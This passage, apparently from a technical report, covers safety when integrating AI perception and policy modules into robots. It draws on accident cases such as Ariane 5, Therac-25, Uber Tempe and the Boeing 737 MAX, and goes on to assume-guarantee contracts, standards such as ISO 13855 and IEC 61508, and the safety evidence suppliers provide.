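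The main difficulty for a firm that builds in AI modules is that the claims contain so little detail. Each has a narrative of one to three sentences. In 55% of the claims, the reviewers could not tell from the narrative whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it had power. In one case, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and the wheel moved and ran over the worker's hand. A reader cannot tell from a narrative like this whether a sensor missed the hand, whether the vehicle had a sensor there, or which firm had supplied it.

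Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, had the same problem with severe injury reports to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones, and called for more structured and detailed narratives. The stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while the mobile ones mainly broke legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. A module that reliably detects a standing adult may miss a hand reaching into a gripper, so a supplier that has tested only whole people should tell the integrator.

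No count of this kind shows what share of robot injuries comes from a misunderstanding between a supplier and an integrator. The detail has to come from single cases that were investigated at length, and these are not representative. They are famous because many people died, the equipment was very expensive or the technology was new. Most failed integrations probably end in a delayed delivery or a crushed finger, and these don't get long reports. Even long reports don't always identify the cause. Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, found that investigators of several spacecraft accidents blamed the software but never examined how its developers had come to write it that way.

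### Ariane 5: values outside the old range

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about half a minute into its first flight, on 4 June 1996, after its inertial reference system failed. This unit measures the rocket's position and movement, and its software came from the older Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which holds nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated a diagnostic message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

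Each decision behind this had made sense at the time. Easterbrook (2005) explains in lecture slides that analysis for Ariane 4 had indicated that the overflow was physically impossible, and that the developers left the conversion unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They designed the unit to shut down after an error because they expected random hardware faults, which a backup can help with. The routine kept running after lift-off only because Ariane 4 had needed it for late interruptions of the countdown, and the Ariane 5 engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

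The inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference unit. The specification also omitted the limits created by how the supplier had written the program. The board thought a "declaration of limitation" would have exposed the mismatch, and that every mission-critical device should have one. The reasoning about the number conversion that failed was buried in the project's documentation, where an outside reviewer was unlikely to find it.

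Of all the cases here, this is the one a written assumption would most probably have prevented. If the maximum value had been written down, an engineer could have compared it with the planned trajectory in an afternoon. Testing the real unit with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would also have revealed the fault, but the programme's system tests used a simulation of the unit. The limit of a learned module is harder to write down. A person detector loses accuracy gradually as images differ more from its training data, with no fixed limit like 32,767, and it does not shut down when this happens.

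### Mars Climate Orbiter: a specification nobody checked against

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 as it arrived at Mars. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, had supplied the ground program that calculated how much each firing of the small thrusters had pushed the spacecraft. The program gave its results in pound-force seconds, but the navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory took them to be newton-seconds and so underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The errors added up over the months of the flight, and the spacecraft passed Mars at an estimated altitude of 57 km instead of the planned 226 km, too deep in the atmosphere to survive.

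The navigators had good reason to assume metric units, because the interface specification required them. The mishap investigation board, as quoted in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, found that the contractor had not properly used this specification when developing and testing the program. End-to-end testing apparently never took place. Some navigators had noticed that the trajectory did not quite fit, but they raised it informally instead of through the project's system for reporting anomalies.

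In this case the assumption was written down, but the mission still failed. Preventing the loss would have required running the contractor's program on a thruster firing with a known result and comparing the program's output with that result. An integrator can test a perception module the same way, by having a colleague stand exactly three metres from the camera and checking that the module reports three metres. If it reports about ten, it is probably working in feet.

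### Therac-25: a safeguard that had hidden the fault

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from the Canadian company AECL, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Prokop's table lists four deaths and two people with lasting injuries. Jones, in *Quantifying Software Failure and Disasters*, puts some of the doses at 100 times the prescribed amount.

AECL's Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it produced by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, the software could miss part of the correction, and the strong beam then reached the patient with no target in between. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993, largely from US Food and Drug Administration files. They report that the older Therac-20 had the same software fault,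 but its independent electrical circuits stopped the beam, so the fault at worst blew a fuse. AECL reused software from the older machines in the Therac-25 but left out the independent circuits and relied on the software instead.

AECL's safety analysis covered hardware failures but left out software errors, reasoning that testing and field use had already reduced them. But much of that use was on machines whose hardware interlocks made the errors harmless. Before 1986 nobody had connected the blown fuses with the software, so nobody could have listed the need for an interlock as a known limit of the program. AECL could still have recorded which machines its experience came from, and somebody might then have asked whether that experience applied to a machine without the interlocks.

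The same question arises when Firm A advertises a million operating hours without an injury. If all the robots in that record also had a laser scanner that stopped them before they touched anyone, the million hours show very little about A's detector. Firm C needs to know this because it wants to use the detector without the scanner.

### Tesla in Florida: crossing traffic

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across the road. The car's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead, was on. Neither Autopilot nor the automatic emergency braking reacted, and the driver died.

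Tesla had bought the camera's vision system from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. After the crash, Mobileye stated that emergency braking systems of that generation were for avoiding rear-end collisions and that, from 2018, its own products would handle vehicles turning across the car's path. Braking for this truck was therefore outside the module's operating domain, the range of places, conditions and tasks for which its maker intended it. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot on limited-access highways, where hardly any traffic crosses, but the car did not enforce this. The driver had switched Autopilot on where side roads met the highway.

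The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation. It also blamed Tesla's design, which allowed drivers to stop paying attention for long periods. In 37 minutes with Autopilot on, the car had detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build in technical limits so that such systems work only in the conditions they were designed for.

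The existing sentence in the manual had no effect, so another would probably not have saved the driver. An integrator that knows a module cannot handle crossing traffic can either keep the machine away from such traffic or add a sensor that detects it. Tesla left its customers to deal with the limit. In March 2019, another Tesla with Autopilot on struck a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and killed its driver, although Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's system with its own.

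### Uber in Tempe: disabled emergency braking

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The bought-in component was the car, a Volvo XC90, which Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. Uber was testing it on public roads with an operator behind the wheel.

According to the NTSB's investigation, Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its developers had not provided for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Its classification of her switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict her path. When it calculated that a collision was coming, it withheld braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid hard braking after false alarms.

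Volvo had built the car with emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber said it did this because its radar worked on the same frequencies as Volvo's and because nobody had designed the brake controller to choose between braking commands from two systems. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

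Uber knew that it had switched off Volvo's braking, so it would have learned nothing new from a note from Volvo. But it had not decided who or what would do the job instead. In practice, this fell to the operator, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. A robot integrator faces a similar choice if an arm's built-in collision detection keeps interrupting a learned policy. The integrator may have a good reason to turn the detection off, but its risk assessment then has to show what takes over.

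### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an expected response

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing appeared to meet the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took this angle from a single sensor, although each aircraft had two. In both accidents that sensor gave a value far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

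Boeing had expected pilots to recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and stop it with a procedure they already knew. The Indonesian investigators found that this expectation followed the industry's guidelines but was wrong. They also found that it had justified using a single sensor, because a second seemed unnecessary if pilots could be relied on to correct a false activation. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, the pilots also had a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, as the NTSB pointed out in its 2019 safety recommendations.

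Boeing's hazard assessment recorded how pilots were expected to respond, but the pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Telling them would have helped but might not have been enough, since the Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from the first accident and still lost control. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and switch off when they disagreed, which would have protected the aircraft without relying on the pilots' reactions.

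The aircraft also had a simpler integration fault. Boeing had specified a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning in the display software it received worked only on aircraft with an optional extra gauge, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing noticed the discrepancy in 2017, after the first deliveries, and postponed the correction. This requirement was also in writing, and an acceptance test on an aircraft without the gauge would have shown that the software did not meet it.

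### Accidents with robots since 2023

A robotaxi crash has had the most thorough public investigation of any recent accident involving a learned perception system. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

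Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired, found that the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after side impacts so that it would not block traffic. One camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not keep track of them. Cruise had developed the driving system itself, so no supplier had withheld a condition of use. The unstated assumption was that the car could safely move after a collision. Writing it down would have helped only if somebody had then asked how the car could check that nobody was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions.

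Integrators of robot arms also have to consider that an arm that retracts after a collision may pull a trapped hand with it.

Public accounts of industrial robot failures are much less detailed. In November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers in South Korea crushed a technician who was checking its sensor. Press reports from the start of the investigation, citing the police, suggested that the robot had misidentified the technician as a box. That would be a clear perception error, but it was only a first guess, and it does not show what each firm had assumed.

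### Types of integration failure

The table below sorts the cases by type of failure. The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, and the number of rows for each type does not indicate how common that type is.

| Type of failure | Case | Was the condition in writing? | What would probably have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reused part meets values outside its old range | Ariane 5 | Only deep in the project's documents | A stated limit, compared with the new trajectory |
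| Two firms use different units | Mars Climate Orbiter | Yes, in the interface specification | A test with a known result |
| A safeguard that hid a fault is missing from the new machine | Therac-25 | No, nobody knew of the fault | An independent interlock, and a record of the conditions behind the field experience |
| The machine operates outside the module's operating domain | Tesla, Williston | Partly, in the driver's manual | A technical restriction on use, or another sensor |
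| The integrator disables a safeguard of the bought-in part | Uber, Tempe | The integrator knew | A replacement for the safeguard |
| A function depends on one input | Boeing 737 MAX | The integrator knew | A comparison with the second sensor |
| People do not respond as the maker expected | Boeing 737 MAX | Yes, but not in the pilots' manuals | Trials with realistic alarms, and a design that needs no quick response |
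| Delivered software does not meet the specification | Boeing 737 MAX, sensor warning | Yes | An acceptance test in every configuration on sale |
| A reaction intended to be safe causes harm | Cruise, San Francisco | No | A check for trapped people before the machine moves again |

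## Stating the assumptions at the module's interface

In several of these accidents, one firm relied on a condition that another had never seen, or had never compared with its own design. Software engineers write such conditions down in an assume-guarantee contract, which states what a module guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For Firm A's person detector, the guarantee might be that it reports 99.9% of standing adults up to six metres away within 0.2 seconds of the camera taking the image. The assumptions might be a clear view, at least 200 lux of light and a camera between 1.0 and 1.5 metres above the floor.

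*ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with learned parts, treats a contract as satisfied whenever the assumptions logically imply the guarantee. So if the light falls to 50 lux, Firm A has kept its contract even if the detector reports nobody.

*ScenicProver* also defines the probability of satisfying a contract. A run in which the assumptions fail counts as a success, which can inflate this figure. If the light is good enough in only 10% of test runs, and the detector fails in half of those, the contract still holds in 95% of all runs, even though the detector works only half the time in the light it was made for. Firm C should instead ask how often the guarantee holds when the assumptions do.

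An assumption is useful only if someone can find out when it is false. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, therefore excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" when they collected 423 assumptions from 104 research papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Only 8.5% of the labels they gave these assumptions concerned sensing and perception, while more than half concerned mathematical models. Many of the papers relied on accurate sensing without listing it as an assumption. Since these papers were written to give guarantees, integrators can hardly expect a product manual to state its assumptions more fully unless they ask.

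### Matching assumptions with guarantees

C combines the contracts by finding what makes each assumption true in its own robot. The camera height follows from C's drawings. The warehouse operator has to provide the light, so C puts the 200 lux figure in the user instructions. The clear view depends on where B's policy moves the arm. B has guaranteed nothing about that, so C has to restrict the arm or move the camera. If C finds nothing that makes an assumption true, it cannot rely on the guarantee that depends on it.

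Two sound modules can fail together when C skips this check. Suppose A measured its detector's delay as 0.2 seconds on a particular model of computer, and B tested its policy on the same model. To save money and battery power, C runs both modules on one computer. Whenever the policy works out a difficult grasp, it uses most of the graphics processor, and the detector's results arrive 0.2 seconds later than A measured. Each supplier assumed that its module would have the computer to itself, as it did in the laboratory. C will notice the conflict in the documents only if at least one supplier wrote this assumption down.

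C also has to look for assumptions that depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the detector works only while the robot drives slower than 1 m/s, and the robot slows to that speed only when the detector reports someone. A robot going too fast may then miss a person and so fail to slow down. A fixed speed limit of 1 m/s would break the circle.

The calculation can also run backwards, from the machine to the module. *Pacti* (2023) does this for a self-driving car at a crosswalk. The method starts with a safety requirement for the whole car and a contract for its controller, and calculates how reliably the object detector must recognise what is on the crosswalk. C could do the same before choosing a supplier. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes related work that derives the weakest assumptions about a learned part under which the system is still correct, and points out that this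 work does not consider any actual perception module. C may therefore end up with a specification that nobody can meet.

### Three established formats

Other industries have had formats for this kind of information for years. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term "safety element out of context" for a part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The maker of a brake-control chip, for example, assumes which safety requirements a car will place on the chip and what the rest of the car will do, such as restarting the chip if it hangs. It designs and tests the chip against these assumptions. The firm that builds the chip into a car then checks each assumption against that car. If one does not hold, somebody has to change the chip or the car, or show that the difference does not matter.

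IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a safety manual for every part that a supplier claims is compliant. According to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a hardware manual gives failure modes and failure rates, while a software manual covers matters such as interfaces, the run-time environment, computing resources and compatibility. The supplier must also state the assumptions behind the software's design and the safe state the software reverts to after certain failures. IEC 61508 does not require a certificate, and a part that has one but no safety manual does not comply. The association also warns that the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case.

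There is no fixed list of what a person detector's manual must contain, as there is for some other devices. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a specification for safety-related communication between machines, lists what a device's manual must contain where relevant, including how the buyer can calculate the safety function's response time.

Railway signalling has the strictest rule for passing conditions on. Under EN 50129, as printed in NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), a supplier lists its product's "safety-related application conditions". A firm that builds the product into a larger system must show that it has fulfilled each condition or passed it on as a condition for the next user. C would be passing on the 200 lux condition. A new edition, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), replaced this text in May, and its summary of the main changes does not mention this rule.

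The railway rule prevents conditions from getting lost, but they can pile up. Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, warn that they can easily cause difficulties. A supplier can save itself work by turning every weakness into a condition, which may leave the last firm in the chain with a list that nobody can follow.

EN 50129 also has rules for bought-in equipment that was not developed to the standard and is too complex for a complete, deterministic model of its functions. A neural network fits this description quite well. Under the 2018 text, the buyer needs to know at least the equipment's functions, interfaces, hardware and software constraints, failure rate and conditions of use. The buyer then identifies the dangerous failures visible from outside. For each serious one, the buyer must show that it cannot credibly occur, provide a full safety demonstration,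 or add something outside the equipment that brings about a safe state in time.

### What to state about a perception module

The supplier starts with the sensor, naming the camera model, lens, resolution and exposure settings. A wider lens makes a person at four metres look as small as one at six, which shortens the detector's range. If the integrator may use other cameras, the supplier has to state which properties they must share with the camera used in its tests.

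C needs to know the permitted mounting height and tilt, and the areas the sensor cannot see. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers, covers sensors that monitor a three-dimensional space around a robot from above. These sensors cannot measure exactly, so the monitored space has to end a little above the floor. In a test with 43 pupils aged 14 or over, 41 crawled under a zone that began 300 mm above the floor, but only one got under it at 200 mm. A supplier that states only its sensor's range leaves out this gap.

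Calibration gives the software the camera's exact position and direction. The supplier should describe how to calibrate the camera, how often to repeat this and how much calibration error the module can tolerate. Suppose the module estimates distance from the point where a person's feet meet the floor. If a camera 1.2 metres above the floor has tilted by one degree without anyone noticing, a person four metres away may appear to be almost 4.3 metres away. A bump from a forklift could tilt the camera that much.

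The supplier should state the lower and upper limits for light, and address glare, flickering lamps and sudden changes, such as when the robot drives out of a dark aisle towards an open loading door. "Detects persons" is too vague. The supplier should list the ages, body sizes and postures it tested, and say whether the figures cover people who are partly hidden, sit in a wheelchair or carry a large box. It should also say which clothing it tested, and whether this included hooded jackets, high-visibility vests and dark overalls against a dark background. If the test data contained no children, the integrator has to keep them away or detect them by other means.

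The next items concern what the output numbers mean. A position needs a unit, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed, and a coordinate frame (an origin and the directions of the axes). C must know whether "three metres ahead" means ahead of the camera or of the robot's front edge, and which part of a person's body the position refers to. If the position is that of the middle of the torso, an outstretched hand may be most of a metre closer.

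Each result also needs a timestamp, and the supplier has to say which clock it comes from and whether it marks when the image was taken or when the module produced the output. If C mistakes one for the other and the delay is 0.2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s is 32 centimetres from where the robot places them. The supplier must also give the worst-case delay, measured from the image to the output on a hot and busy computer. An average of 0.05 seconds is of little use if one result in a thousand takes 0.3. If the module reports a person only after finding them in several images in a row, the worst-case figure has to include the time those images take.

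The supplier ties these figures to a processor model, versions of the supporting software and a numerical precision. Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers, and an integrator may convert it to 8-bit numbers so that it runs faster on a cheaper chip. The conversion slightly changes the results. If the detection threshold is 0.5, a person who scored 0.51 with the original network may score 0.49 with the converted one and no longer be detected. The supplier should therefore say whether its test results apply to the converted network.

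That confidence score looks like a probability but may not be one. The supplier has to say whether detections scored 0.9 are correct nine times out of ten, which data it used to check this, and whether the integrator may change the threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the interface has to specify much more than an output format, so that later software does not treat an uncertain prediction as a fact.

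Finally, C needs to know what the module outputs when it fails. A detector with mud on its lens might send an error code, repeat its last result or send an empty list. The empty list is the most dangerous, because the robot cannot distinguish it from a view with nobody in it. The supplier should reserve the empty list for images that the module was able to check. Lost images need a limit too. Li and colleagues give the example of a controller whose proof of safety holds only if at most *k* measurements are missing from every window of *m*. A person detector could have a similar condition, such as at most one lost image in any ten.

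### What to state about a policy module

A policy works with the robot body its developer trained it on, or with a stated range of bodies. B therefore has to name the arm, the gripper, the cameras and their positions. Even a longer gripper finger can matter, because the policy may have learned how far to lower the wrist, and the longer finger would then reach the shelf while the wrist still had two centimetres to descend.

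The command type defines what the output numbers represent, for example joint angles, speeds, motor torques or small changes in the gripper's position. The rate is how often the robot must carry out a command. If each command from B's policy moves the gripper one centimetre and B ran the policy ten times a second, the gripper moved at 10 cm/s. If C runs the same policy twenty times a second to make the robot more responsive, the gripper moves at 20 cm/s, even though nobody has changed a speed setting. Many policies also produce a batch of commands at once. B should state how much time a batch covers and whether the policy uses new camera images before the batch ends, since a policy that runs for a full second without new images will not react to a hand that appears during that second.

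If B never saw its policy push hard during tests, the reason may be that its laboratory arm switched off at 100 newtons. The Therac-25 had the same problem. B can avoid it by listing every limit that was active in its tests and saying which ones C must enforce elsewhere.

For tasks, B should list the objects, weights, shelf heights and surfaces it tested, with a success rate for each group. It should also describe the failures, because dropping one item in fifty is more dangerous with bottles of bleach than with socks. If the policy accepts instructions in words, B must state the languages and wording permitted, who may give instructions, and what the policy does with an instruction outside the list. The policy may handle every word in "Hand me the knife" well, but B may never have tested it handing anything to a person.

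Stopping and recovery are easy to overlook, because in B's tests the task usually runs to its end. C's robot will stop whenever someone comes near. After a stop, the policy may still have commands waiting that it computed before the person arrived, and the robot may carry them out as soon as the motors have power again. B should say how to clear them. It should also say whether C may cut the power in the middle of a grasp, and whether the gripper then keeps hold of the item. Finally, B should say how many times the policy will retry a failed grasp, because a policy with no limit can keep pushing against a jammed box or a person's trapped arm.

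### How a slower computer lengthens the safe distance

C needs the worst-case delay to decide how far from a person the robot must begin to stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard ISO 13855, covers this calculation. The basic formula is

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance, and K is the speed at which a person approaches. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor responds until the danger has ended, including the time the machine takes to stop. D_DS is how far a part of the body can reach past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts, and Z is any further allowances. DGUV uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the speed for hands and arms is 2 m/s, and S may never be less than 100 mm.

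Suppose C's robot is standing still and only its arm is moving. The detector takes 0.2 seconds and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, so T is 0.5 seconds. In that time, a person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 metres. If the shared computer adds 0.2 seconds, the distance rises to 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres. If C has set up the robot for the shorter distance, the arm will still be moving when the person reaches it.

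The allowances can be larger than the walking distance. One DGUV example uses a device that reliably detects objects of 70 mm or more. The device may miss an arm, so DGUV adds 850 mm for an outstretched arm, as well as 50 mm for errors in the measured position and 70 mm for the size of the object. With these allowances, C's distance would be 1.77 metres on the fast computer and 2.09 metres on the slow one.

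However, C cannot simply copy these values, because they depend on the smallest test object that a device reliably detects, and a network trained to recognise people may ignore a 70 mm cylinder. ISO's list of the vision-based devices its standard covers includes those that use stereo cameras or reference patterns, but no learned detectors. DGUV allows for the whole arm even with a device that detects nothing smaller than 200 mm, and C should allow at least as much unless A can show that its module reliably detects hands and arms.

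When the robot moves towards the person, the calculation must also include the distances it covers before and during braking. A robot driving at 1 m/s covers 0.20 metres in the 0.2 seconds before it begins to brake, and another 0.15 metres if it then brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds. The person's 0.80 metres and the robot's 0.35 make 1.15 metres before any allowances. With the slower computer, the robot drives at full speed for 0.4 seconds and covers 0.55 metres in all, and the total comes to 1.67 metres. The extra 0.2 seconds of delay adds 0.52 metres, rather than the 0.32 it adds when only the person is moving, because the two are approaching each other at 2.6 m/s.

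A moving machine needs further allowances under Z. DGUV lists allowances for errors in the machine's measured position, vehicles with too little clearance above the floor, and brakes that lose force over time. ISO 13855 now has a chapter on "dynamic" separation distances, which change as the machine moves. It includes the case where nobody knows which direction people will come from. C will probably need this chapter for a robot that drives around a warehouse.

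The ISO standard states its own assumptions. It applies to people aged 14 or over and does not cover running, jumping or falling. A person running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 metres in half a second. The current edition also has a mandatory annex on the time and distance information that suppliers must provide, which C can cite when it asks A for a worst-case delay.

### What Annex XI does not ask for

Under Annex VI of the old machinery law, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), the assembly instructions only had to describe the conditions for correct incorporation. The Machinery Regulation keeps this general duty and adds the minimum list in Annex XI, items (a) to (n). The table compares that list with what the integrator of an AI module needs to know.

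| What the integrator needs | Nearest item in Annex XI | What the item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor, mounting and calibration | (d) attachment and connection; (k) adjustment | How much error the module tolerates |
| Light, people, clothing and tasks | (c) warnings about wrong uses known from experience | The range in which the module works |
| Coordinate frames, units and timestamps | (b) diagrams and explanations for incorporation | Any mention of data |
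| Worst-case delay | None | The whole subject |
| Computing hardware and numerical precision | (m) spare parts that affect safety | Hardware that the integrator chooses |
| Confidence scores | None | The whole subject |
| Output after a failure | (h) conditions for foreseeable breakdowns; (j) what to do after one | What the rest of the machine receives |
| Robot body, command type and rate | (d) connection; (g) tools that may be fitted | The meaning and timing of commands |
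| Force and speed limits enforced elsewhere | None | Any protection the supplier relied on in its tests |
| Permitted instructions | (c) warnings about wrong uses | What the supplier tested |
| Stopping and recovery | (j) how to clear a blockage safely | How the software behaves when it restarts |

Almost everything in Annex XI would count as an assumption in a contract. European Union law does not require the instructions to specify how often a detector misses people or how late its results may be. This omission matters less for a bracket or a brake, because the integrator can usually find the strength or braking force on a data sheet and measure it. Item (b) also covers explanations for "checking its correct functioning", so a supplier could use it to provide a set of test images with the expected results.

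The general duty still covers the delay if safety depends on it, but C cannot tell that the delay has been omitted when the list has no item for it. B's policy is most likely an ordinary component, so C has to ask for all of this in the contract.

### Operating domains and "similar to the training data"

Many of these assumptions together form the module's operating domain. Some of the domain's limits are easy to check with a light meter or a tape measure. But a learned module also depends on the robot's surroundings resembling the module's training data, including in ways nobody thought to list.

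Li and colleagues' example of a proper assumption is that the observations during operation follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate the model. This assumption can be false, and statistical tests can reveal when it is. In practice, C would find it hard to test, because C would need A's training data, which A may not want to share, and many images from a warehouse that may not have bought the robot yet. A test that found no difference could also miss a rare case, such as the one worker who wears a mascot costume on Fridays.

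One proposal is to divide the operating domain into separate situations and give a figure for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tried this with a detector on a public collection of driving images. Overall, it found 65% of the people. On clear days the share was about the same, but on rainy nights it was 58%, and in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22. The overall figure gives no hint of this. (People in driving images are often small and far away, so none of these figures applies to a warehouse.)

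The method also shows how little evidence there is for rare situations. Herd and colleagues estimate the success rate from *r* successes and *s* failures as (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2). This equals one half when there are no data and approaches the observed rate as data accumulate. For the fog it gives 6/24, or 25%. A truck on a foggy night appeared only once, and the detector missed it, so the estimate is 1/3 rather than zero, and its uncertainty is high. C could respond to such a result by keeping the robot out of fog or asking for more tests.

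Dividing up the domain by six conditions with four levels each already produces 4,096 situations, most of which will have no data. The method assumes a roughly constant failure rate within each situation, which is wrong if an unlisted condition, such as dark clothing, also affects the rate. The machine also has to recognise which situation it is in. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned results from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. They leave combining contracts from several modules, which C needs, to future work.

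Perception contracts replace the success rate with a bound on error. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), such a contract describes a set of possible outputs that includes everything the real module produces over a stated part of its environment. Engineers then prove that the whole system is safe for every output in that set. Earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane. Contracts suit a module that measures a position slightly wrongly, but they are harder to apply to a person detector, whose worst error is failing to report a person who is there.

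The bounds can also come from statistics. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points to work based on conformal prediction, a method that uses examples kept out of training to calculate an error margin that should cover a chosen share of new cases. The margin is valid only if the new cases come from the same distribution as those examples, so the method still needs the assumption that was hard to state. The paper also suggests having large AI models search natural-language documents for missing assumptions. That could help C compare the manuals of A and B, though a search that finds no gaps would not prove that there are none.

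Even if A cannot define similarity, it can still describe where its data came from. It might write that it recorded the training images in twelve heated warehouses with white ceiling lamps, in three countries. If someone at C knows that the first customer runs a cold store, where people wear padded suits and their breath fogs the air, they will then know to ask about those conditions.

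## Producing safety evidence before the machine is known

Firm A can print "detects 99.9% of standing adults" on a data sheet without having tested anything, so Firm C needs evidence for the figure. Firm A has to produce that evidence before it knows which robot the detector will go into. Makers of conventional safety sensors have always had to do this, but their methods only partly suit a neural network.

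### What a conventional certificate rests on

A certificate for a safety radar from the sensor maker Leuze gives a probability of dangerous failure of 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. It also gives a diagnostic coverage of over 99%, the share of dangerous faults that the radar's self-tests catch. The failure rate is equivalent to about one dangerous failure in 7,300 years, which is too long to test, so engineers calculate it. They take known failure rates for the electronic parts, work out which failures would be dangerous and escape the self-tests, and add up the rates of those failures. The certificate confirms performance level d, provided that the user follows the instructions on position, installation and use.

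Software doesn't wear out, so the sum excludes it. A programming error is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and recurs until somebody changes the design or the process. IEC 61508 addresses such errors through a controlled development process in which engineers specify what the program must do, review the code against this specification, test each requirement and keep records that an assessor can follow. The hardware figures and the process together support a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. SIL 2 roughly corresponds to performance level d, and SIL 1 to levels b and c.

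Suppose A's detector misses a worker who is kneeling to tie a shoe. Hardware failure rates don't cover this miss, because nothing has broken. It is closer to a systematic failure, since the same image will produce the same miss every time, but no line of code is faulty. There is also no full specification to check the network against. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, the choice of training data takes the place of a full specification. Even if A follows every step of a conventional process, it may still not know how often its detector misses people.

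### The supplier's evidence, step by step

A starts with a hazard analysis, for which it has to assume a machine. This might be a wheeled robot that drives indoors at up to 1.5 m/s and stops when the detector reports someone within three metres. A then lists the detector errors that could cause this robot to hurt someone, such as a missing report, a late report, or one that places the person farther away than they are. It looks for possible causes of each error, such as a trolley that hides half of a person. If C's robot drives at 2 m/s, C has to redo the parts of the analysis that depend on speed.

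Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues went through this process at a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, for a robot arm that has to stop when a person comes near (*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, 2026). They began with the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a worker must be improbable. The network must therefore rarely miss a person, but they could not derive a definite accuracy for it at the outset, even though they had a real arm in their laboratory, which A does not. They recommend starting with incomplete requirements and refining them through repeated rounds of data collection, training and testing.

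Next, A turns the hazards into requirements for its data. TR 5469 has four criteria for this. For the kneeling worker, A would check that:

- the data contain kneeling people at all;
- these people kneel at various distances and angles, in various clothes and kinds of light;
- there are enough such images to support the detection rate that A wants to claim;
- a small change to an image, such as slightly more light, does not change the result.

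Someone also has to mark every person in every image, because a module's failure to detect a person cannot be counted if the labeller overlooked that person too. In a project at the University of Augsburg, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (*KoARob*) used one of the networks under test to estimate where a worker's joints were, then corrected the estimates by hand. They switched networks regularly so that the labels would not favour any one of them.

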